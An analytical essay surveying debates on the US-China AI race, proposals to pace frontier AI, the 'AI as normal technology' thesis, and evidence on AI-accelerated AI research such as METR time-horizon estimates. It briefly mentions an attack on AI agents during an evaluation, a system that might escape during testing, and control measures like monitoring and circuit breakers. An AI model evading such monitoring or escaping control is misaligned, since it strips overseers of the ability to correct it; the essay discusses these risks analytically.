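The ratio is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at ten to one in 2025. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at roughly seven to one in November 2026. All these estimates give America a large advantage, and the argument would hold even if the lowest were right.

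### How the advantage could disappear

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. China might pool its computing power when America can't, export controls might fail, or America might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling matters because a country's total computing power isn't all available to train one model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real question is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one company to match the Americans. It judged that China had enough to match a leading training run of about 100,000 chips and perhaps to keep up as American companies moved to 300,000 or 500,000, although a single model might need millions by 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that one American company holds a fifth of America's AI computing power, or 1.8 times China's total. If China put half of its total into one research project, the American company could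 match it with about 28% of its own. The company could spare that much, but it is nearly twice what Larsen and Dean's cap would allow. Pooling would also have a downside for China, because its other AI companies would have to give up chips they need for their customers.

The second danger is already partly real. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is about a million H100-generation chips, ten times as many as in the training run CSIS used as its benchmark. It is also unclear how firmly Washington will enforce the controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but considers something in between more likely.

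If the national ratio fell from nine to three, and the leading company's advantage shrank in proportion, its research would be only about 8% faster than its Chinese counterpart's. That would leave almost no lead to give up for safety. This is why Amodei combines pacing with stricter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants to stop China from renting American data centres remotely and from distilling American models, which means training its own models on their answers. Pacing would already reduce the American lead, and selling advanced chips to China would reduce it further.

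America might also slow down and find too late that China had moved ahead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if America slowed down, not how large it is today. Some of China's progress is homegrown, but some depends on America, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. Tilmanr and Schaeffer would deal with distillation first, since it probably matters a lot and is relatively easy to fix. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that pacing at home would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy and steal if American companies had weaker models.

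If half of a Chinese company's progress came from copying, halving the speed of the American frontier might slow the company by a quarter. This estimate holds best when the company is close behind, because one further back can keep copying existing American models until it catches up, however slowly the frontier moves. Pacing would be easier to reverse than a long halt, since an American company that had moved chips from research to serving customers could move them back. But the US government would still have to notice in time that China was catching up, which would be hard if the Chinese project were secret.

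### Who gains from a slower frontier

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) thinks readers should judge Amodei's plan with in mind that he runs one of the companies a slowdown might help. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and wasn't worried enough to delay going public. If every company has to slow down, the leader is likely to stay in front. Anthropic also already does the testing and auditing that Amodei wants the government to require, so the rules would burden its competitors more.

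Karpf's best point is that embedded evaluators may not stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are severe. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. And if they work beside Anthropic's staff with the same skills and a fraction of the salary, they will eventually apply for jobs there.

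The Hugging Face investigation gives some support to both men. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Even so, OpenAI invited the team back twice and handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and the published report is not flattering. Outside evaluators can evidently find out a great deal when a company cooperates, but they have no power to make it do so.

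By November Amodei had accepted much of this. Stanton quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that refused to take part could endanger the public. In his second essay he proposes making embedded evaluators compulsory and letting the government block dangerous models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that complying with these rules should not protect a company from lawsuits and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company seeking only an advantage over its competitors would be unlikely to ask for either. But the law alone wouldn't solve the problem of pay, and Anthropic would still benefit if everyone had to slow down at once.

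Many Chinese commentators see the proposal as containment. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes several experts who think that Amodei and the officials who reject a moratorium both want to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, says that American companies have grown nervous as Chinese models improve, and that they "all want others to slow down while they keep running."

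The charge that nobody will really slow down is too strong, given Anthropic's delay. The charge of containment is harder to answer, because Amodei openly wants to keep China behind. He would reply that this is necessary to stop authoritarian governments from building the technology first. In a 2026 post setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that cooperation with China on safety is most likely to succeed if America defends its lead in computing power first. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once it is clearly losing rests on similar reasoning.

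China may not accept those terms. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks it will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and he would have the United States use the threat of throttling China to encourage a mutual one. Threats might get Beijing to negotiate, but they might also convince it that the experts in the Global Times are right. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that if the risks are as large as he says, governance can't be limited to one coalition, and the United Nations should begin work on verification before the next big leap in capability.

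Critics of racing complain instead that Amodei has given up too little. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and pushing other companies to do the same.

Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can lead the others to act more responsibly, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take more interest in it. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and he adds in a footnote to the second essay that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz responds that if Anthropic could set a good example from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward. He considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, but he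 agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, which Amodei shares with the people Amodei is trying to slow down, "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

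## The case that AI is powerful but gradual

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a fuller answer to Bauschard's question about how a slightly better model would turn into power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that it would happen slowly, because people and organisations first have to change how they work, and that takes decades.

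Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be "normal" in their sense and still transform the economy. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, which acts for itself and may become superintelligent. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. Their claim that AI is normal is partly a description of current systems, partly a prediction, and partly advice to treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They offer the prediction as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so a reader could agree with them about the median and still see a one-in-five chance of something much worse.

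"AI as Normal Technology" separates invention, the development of new AI methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and from diffusion, the widespread adoption of those products. Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, illustrates the difference with legal research. A company that trains a better language model has made an invention, and one that builds a research tool on it has innovated, but diffusion requires many law firms to adopt the tool. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A model that passes the bar exam can appear suddenly, but a law firm still has to check its work, settle who is liable for its mistakes and perhaps stop billing by the hour.

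### Forty years to electrify the factory

Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity, Alexander's example of a technology with no lasting winner, to show how long a useful technology can take to pay off. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, about 40 years passed between the first central power station in 1881 and the jump in American factory productivity in the 1920s. Engineers had most of the basic technology by the early 1890s, according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*, but electricity supplied only 5% of power in 1900. Its share reached 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930.

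The delay came mostly from the factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they put a motor on every machine, which finally let them arrange the machines in the order the work required and stop one without stopping the others.

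That usually meant a new building. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that replacing factories that still worked didn't pay, so the redesign had to wait until the old ones wore out. The redesign then had a large effect. American factories' productivity, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew about five percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the decade before, and roughly half of that acceleration is statistically associated with the new motors.

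David warned against taking the comparison with computers too literally, and other technologies have taken different lengths of time to affect growth. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the finding that steam did little for British growth until after 1830, because the industries that first used it were such a small part of the economy. Computing contributed to growth sooner than steam had. But the gradual case doesn't depend on AI taking 40 years. If it took ten, a six-month lead in inventing it would still matter much less than how well a country used it.

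### Control without a perfectly aligned model

Slow economic change doesn't by itself make AI safe, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue for safety separately. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they say that one can consistently accept either argument without the other. They argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so needs no scientific breakthrough and doesn't even seem particularly hard.

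The methods for controlling AI come mostly from ordinary engineering. An organisation can give an AI system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that shut it down when something goes wrong. It can also audit the system and, for some software, prove mathematically that certain failures can't occur. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without properly checking them, or the company would lose out to a less careful rival. They expect supervising AI to become a larger part of many people's jobs.

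They also think that training a model to refuse harmful requests will always be an unreliable defence. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud without a lot of information about the sender. The recipient's email provider has a better chance, since it can see that the same message has gone to 50,000 people. So they would put most of the protection where attacks arrive.

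The Hugging Face break-in partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because ordinary security practice is meant to prevent mistakes like leaving the agents a shared software store. But one of the world's leading AI companies made that mistake, so control looks harder in practice than they suggest. Their guide also says that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", but the attack came during a test.

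### Arms races, one industry at a time

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI arms races may happen, with competition leading companies to deploy AI carelessly. They think these races differ so much between industries that each industry's own regulator should deal with them. For accidents, they compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs, but there was no similar race to build reactors. Accidents harmed people near the plant, and the backlash held the industry back in many countries.

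Self-driving cars have followed a similar pattern. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit two years later. Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after one of them dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo expanded more cautiously and outlasted both. Recklessness was bad for business because everyone could see who had caused the harm. The pressure to be careful is weaker when victims can't trace the harm, or when it falls on people far away, as some of Chernobyl's fallout did.

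In 2025 they wrote that talk of an arms race between the United States and China was mostly about developing models, and that they had seen no matching rush to adopt AI haphazardly. They wanted safety advocates to keep pressing policymakers to prevent such a rush, and they also wanted international cooperation. They left military AI out of the essay, so their account addresses the worry that competition makes products unsafe, which is close to what Armstrong and colleagues modelled, but barely addresses Aschenbrenner's worry that one army will suddenly be able to disarm another.

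### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the usual theory that a country rises by being first in a few new industries and collecting the profits while others catch up. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he looked for lessons for AI in two industrial revolutions and in America's later rivalry with Japan, and that all the evidence pointed to something different. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises the book as arguing that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses in nearly every industry, if it spreads the technology widely.

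In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals. The United States was less advanced in science, but it used machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another and trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to do it. A century later, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding argues this was because the United States did more to put computers to work across the rest of its economy.

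If he is right, a country could build the best model and still fall behind a country whose small manufacturers and hospitals made better use of the second-best model. China may be acting on something like this theory. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Xi Jinping has said little about AGI and is pushing companies towards applications, while American companies spend heavily on reaching AGI first.

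Ding's cases took decades to play out, so they are weak evidence about a crisis that might arrive within five years. An earlier article he wrote with Allan Dafoe, *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), helps show where the theory would stop applying. It gives three reasons a technology can deserve a government's attention. Electricity mattered between 1890 and 1920 because its benefits spilled over into the whole economy. Aircraft engines matter because experience accumulates and latecomers struggle to catch up, as Chinese engine makers still do. Nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War, mattered because Britain could cut off the supply.

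AI could matter in all of these ways. Using models across the economy is like using electricity. Advanced chips, which few companies can make, are like nitrates. The race argument requires frontier development to be like aircraft engines, but to a much greater degree, with each generation of AI helping to build the next. Ding's history is good evidence about the use of AI, but it doesn't rule out a self-reinforcing lead, because none of the technologies he studied could carry out the research needed to improve it.

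### Resilience in place of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan summarizes their advice as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." They also want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI's risks. For example, researchers know very little about how attackers use AI, and the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports, which give a selective picture.

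They oppose *nonproliferation*, the policy of keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted companies or governments. They explained their objections in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026 as a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified stopping companies from selling some products. They reply that nonproliferation has been partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the core techniques of AI, they say, are common knowledge, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

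A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would therefore have to keep tightening its rules. It might first license the largest models, then restrict downloadable ones, and later limit what researchers could publish or where they could work. If AI is a normal technology, there would be no catastrophe for these rules to prevent, and they would worsen the harms AI does cause. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those harms to include inequality and the concentration of power, and giving a few firms sole access to the best AI would increase both. The public would also lose useful products. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

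They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on one barrier. Suppose that keeping a model secret would stop 95% of the biological attacks it could otherwise help with. Now suppose instead that customer screening by companies that make DNA to order, tracking of dangerous materials by suppliers, and early detection of outbreaks by hospitals each stop 60% of attacks, independently of the others. Together they stop about 94%. If one fails completely, the other two still stop 84%, but secrecy stops nothing if the model leaks. These figures are invented, and the weak assumption is that the three defenses are independent. An AI good enough to help an attacker get past all three at once would make them much less useful.

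On cybersecurity, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found certain flaws far faster than any person can. They were free to everyone, and defenders gained more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful, with teenagers knocking major websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at risk now. The comparison is also limited because a fuzzer doesn't choose its own targets.

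Some of the spending they want has begun. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes plans to support protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, along with cyber defence for organisations that can't afford much of their own. RAND adds a competitive reason for such spending, since losses from accidents, misuse and disruption reduce what a country gains from AI overall.

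But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge why governments have done so little to build resilience. It requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and utilities to act together, which the American government is bad at, so telling a few AI companies what to do looks easier. This is a problem for their own view, because they count on slow institutions to delay AI's effects but need the same institutions to build defences quickly. A fair comparison would be between nonproliferation as governments would practise it and resilience as they would fund it, both of which look worse than the versions their supporters describe.

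### The 2026 restatement

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In their guide, they wrote that anyone who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing had probably misunderstood it. They restated their position on 10 November 2026, at a time when AI was improving very quickly, as they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to go on improving fast, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed.

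They explain their position with a two-by-two chart. The axes are whether a person takes seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether the person takes seriously the bottlenecks between a capable model and its effects.

| | Gives little weight to bottlenecks | Takes bottlenecks seriously |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes AI's potential seriously** | Technological determinists, including many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics | STABL, which wants to reform institutions |
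| **Gives little weight to AI's potential** | No group named | People who want to protect existing jobs, professions and rules from AI |

Surprisingly, the top-left box includes both people who want to race and people who want to stop. Kapoor and colleagues say that both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every bottleneck. If it does, the speed of AI progress is the main thing that matters, and the only question left is whether to speed it up or slow it down.

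The charge fits Aschenbrenner, who writes of billions of automated engineers, fairly well, but it is less fair to Amodei. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Kapoor and colleagues link to as an example, Amodei says that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions will all hold AI back, though he still expects a century of progress in biology within five to ten years. The charge is least fair to people who want a halt because they fear losing control. They can believe that hospitals will take 20 years to adopt AI and still fear that a system will escape during testing, before any hospital has bought it. They need to agree with the racers only that AI could do something irreversible without society's help.

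Kapoor and colleagues, who argue for the top-right box, agree that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers, but they treat the trials as something to improve. A determinist might instead predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, while a defender of the status quo might simply accept the delay. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test. AI that makes discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 6.4. Making discovery instant would save less than five months more, whereas shortening the trials by a third would save another two years. In an economy full of such bottlenecks, improving the model soon stops being the best way to speed up results.

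Their treatment of recursive self-improvement has changed more. The 2025 guide said that the field was nowhere close to it and that it wouldn't produce superintelligence, because an AI can't remove limits in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. They now list measuring progress towards it first among their research aims, as a source of early warning, though in their first tests AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended research. They haven't abandoned the claim that the decisive limits are outside the AI. But the guide also said that people needn't worry so much about the speed of development, which is harder to maintain while they are trying to provide early warning of self-improvement.

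### What the gradual view recommends

This view gives no reason for either a general pause or a sprint. A pause would delay the benefits and do little about harms that depend on how people use existing models. Reaching the next model a few months early is worth little if most organisations haven't learned to use the last one. RAND counts five AI races between countries: to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the world market for it, and to manage its risks. On the gradual view, adoption and risk management deserve most of the effort that now goes into developing AGI.

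Governments would then help people adopt AI where it is useful. Batabyal's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises the essay's proposals as investment in AI literacy and open data, and careful adoption of AI by public bodies. The rules would differ by sector, since a tool that recommends cancer treatment needs stricter testing than one that drafts advertisements. Many of these rules could come from existing law. Ali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* points out that when railways carried 90% of America's coal, states and Congress regulated their prices. He would apply similar rules to the three companies that control about two-thirds of cloud computing, so that they can't favour their own AI businesses.

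Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Amodei about pacing less than the slogans suggest. They think that testing models before release could help if it gave defenders time to prepare, and they call chip export controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree. They judge a policy more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't yet occurred, if it burdens people who didn't cause them, and if it bypasses the normal democratic process. A law that let the government block a training run would meet the first two conditions but not the third, since Congress would have passed it. Their test would therefore require a strong justification for such a law but wouldn't rule it out.

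### Whether electricity is the right comparison

AI might be able to redesign a workplace around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do. It can already write the software that connects it to a company's records, and a more capable version could train the staff, reorganise the work and prepare the paperwork for regulators. It also needs no new building, because most offices already have the computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes the more basic objection that earlier general-purpose technologies helped people to think and act, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself, so electricity may belong to a different class of technology.

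Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that many delays aren't caused by a shortage of intelligence. Their guide cites American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from failing to modernise is well known. A more intelligent computer wouldn't supply the missing political agreement. This argument holds for hospitals, courts and airports, but new companies can avoid much of the delay. Old factories electrified slowly because their owners had something to lose by rebuilding, but a firm that starts with AI doing most of the work has no existing operation to rebuild. It may still need licences, customers and money, which take time to get, though less time than changing a large organisation.

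Armies and criminals can adopt AI faster still. A general can order soldiers to use a new system, and a government at war can waive its own rules. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up. We can therefore learn little from the history of electrification about the dangers that matter most in a decisive race.

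The name also causes trouble, because Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, and many people would find it odd to call that normal. The guide grants that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, but the authors kept "normal" to signal an alternative to treating AI as exceptional. *AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and argues that a transformation can be slow and still be different in kind from any before it. On this argument, slow adoption is evidence about institutions and shows very little about the technology they are adopting.

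A gradual change can also be hard to undo. Cars took decades to spread, and people had time to notice the deaths, the smoke and the traffic. But by then many American cities had torn up their tramlines and built suburbs that were hard to live in without a car.

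## Whether automated AI research would produce a sudden jump

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could become enormous depends on a sudden jump in ability once AI takes over AI research. If progress stays steady, rivals six months behind will reach each new level six months later and lose little from the delay. Most people who call the race decisive expect something like this jump, unlike most people who compare AI to electricity.

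### How improvement could feed on itself

Suppose AI does all the research that improves AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Software counts as twice as capable when the same chips can do twice as much work of the same quality. Each doubling therefore doubles the speed of the research. But good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the last.

Let r be the number of doublings in software capability that come from each doubling of cumulative research effort, which means all the research done so far. The next doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one, but the AI works twice as fast, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the model gives these times:

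| r | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4, 5.4, 7.2 | nearly 18 years |
| 1.0 | 4, 4, 4 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 4, 3.6, 3.2 | 2 years 1 month |
| 2.0 | 4, 2.8, 2.0 | 1 year 1 month |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand. Even with r at 1.2, they take two years. That is fast, but far slower than in Alexander's story, where the side in the lead goes to sleep and wakes up to starships.

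If a rival follows the same path six months later and copies nothing, the leader's software is already almost three times as capable when the rival starts, whether r is 0.7 or 1.2. After 25 months, the rival is still six months behind in both cases, but the leader's software is 12 times as capable as the rival's if r is 1.2 and only 1.5 times as capable if r is 0.7.

If r stays at 1.2, the model gives infinite capability after about three years. That can't happen, so r must fall as software approaches the limits of what the chips can do. Nobody knows how many doublings would happen before r falls, or how many it would take to get from an AI that matches human researchers to a superintelligence.

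Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI in general, with a middle value of about 1.2. At 0.4 the third doubling would take 32 months, while at 3.6 all ten doublings would take about ten months. That range is too wide to rule out much, and the historical data come from human researchers, who usually had more chips to work with each year.

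### Whether chips would hold it back

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't increase the supply of chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, making the researchers four times as fast only doubles the rate at which they find improvements, unless they also get more chips.

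If the stock of chips is fixed, each doubling of capability speeds up research by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of 2, instead of 2. The ratio between one doubling time and the next becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2), so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. With r at 1.2, the first three doublings would take 4, 5.0 and 6.3 months. The same r can therefore imply that progress speeds up or slows down, depending on whether the estimate already allows for scarce chips.

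People who expect a jump can answer that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Automated researchers might also choose their experiments better, or try out ideas on small models first. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and a full-scale test can occupy much of a company's computing power for weeks. If labour can substitute well for chips, the cap on research computing that Larsen and Dean propose would also gain less time than they hope.

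### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic showed METR internal data on how it trains its models and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured this mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

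But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for r. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

If capabilities are improving twice as fast, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons as follows:

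1. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows at the old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra speed, so they must be arriving about two to three times as fast.
2. If labour and chips matter equally, that requires the square of two to three in labour, or about four to nine times.
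3. A year of rapid progress has already used up the easier ideas, so the speed-up needed today is higher, perhaps 10 times.

She calls the last figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which she finds surprisingly close to it. That agreement deserves little weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

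A doubled pace could also be a one-time gain from useful AI assistants rather than the start of a runaway, with research then holding steady at the new speed. Mowshowitz writes that, on public models alone, someone could argue that progress stepped up once with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise continued as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, because including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. That change is small compared with the estimate's range of 1.3 to 3.

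Cotra has a better argument against the single step. A sustained doubling of the speed of progress implies that AI's contribution is still growing, because ideas get harder to find and the human workforce grows no faster than before. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. One doubling at one company can't settle whether it compounds, which is the question r was meant to answer. But the doubling does give some support to Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

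### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measurement is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly software tasks, and their length is how long they take skilled people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. These figures cover only models that companies have released.

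Steady doubling at that rate is very fast, but the sign of a jump would be doubling times that get shorter. They did get shorter for a while. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That doesn't show acceleration, but it doesn't show that progress slowed in 2026 either, because METR had changed its tasks in between.

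The estimated doubling time depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. In January, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because older models scored lower on the new set. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set.

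ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical worker. This could change the doubling time.

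A doubling of task length also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have come from models passing through this 2-to-30-minute range. The best models passed it long ago, so the problem affects comparisons with the past more than the latest figures.

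### How AI does on a company's own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, AI agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model). The researchers who used agents most spent up to $23,000 a day on them.

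These tasks come from real research, which is an advantage over a benchmark, but OpenAI was measuring its own products, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They probably delegate harder work as the agents improve, so the success rate could understate progress. It could also overstate AI's contribution to research as a whole, because researchers may keep the most difficult parts for themselves.

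Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to dispute the forecasts of a jump. He compares estimates of how long a task an agent can complete with an 80% success rate. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 inside Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

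The 80% standard is hard to meet if researchers give agents some impossible tasks, such as fixing a bug that doesn't exist or making an unworkable idea work. Naam answers this objection and others, including the suggestion that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, which he calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

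Even if Naam is right about the 12 minutes, research could still be speeding up a lot. An agent that fails half the time is useful if a researcher can run ten at once and quickly spot which ones succeeded, though this only works for results that are easy to check.

### Research that nobody can check automatically

Much of AI companies' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the attempts that succeed. This works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

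Kapoor and Narayanan think automated research will be held back because AI performs worse on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones. With Bommasani, they describe a "growing chasm" between the two. In a study called CRUX, agents built on frontier models did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

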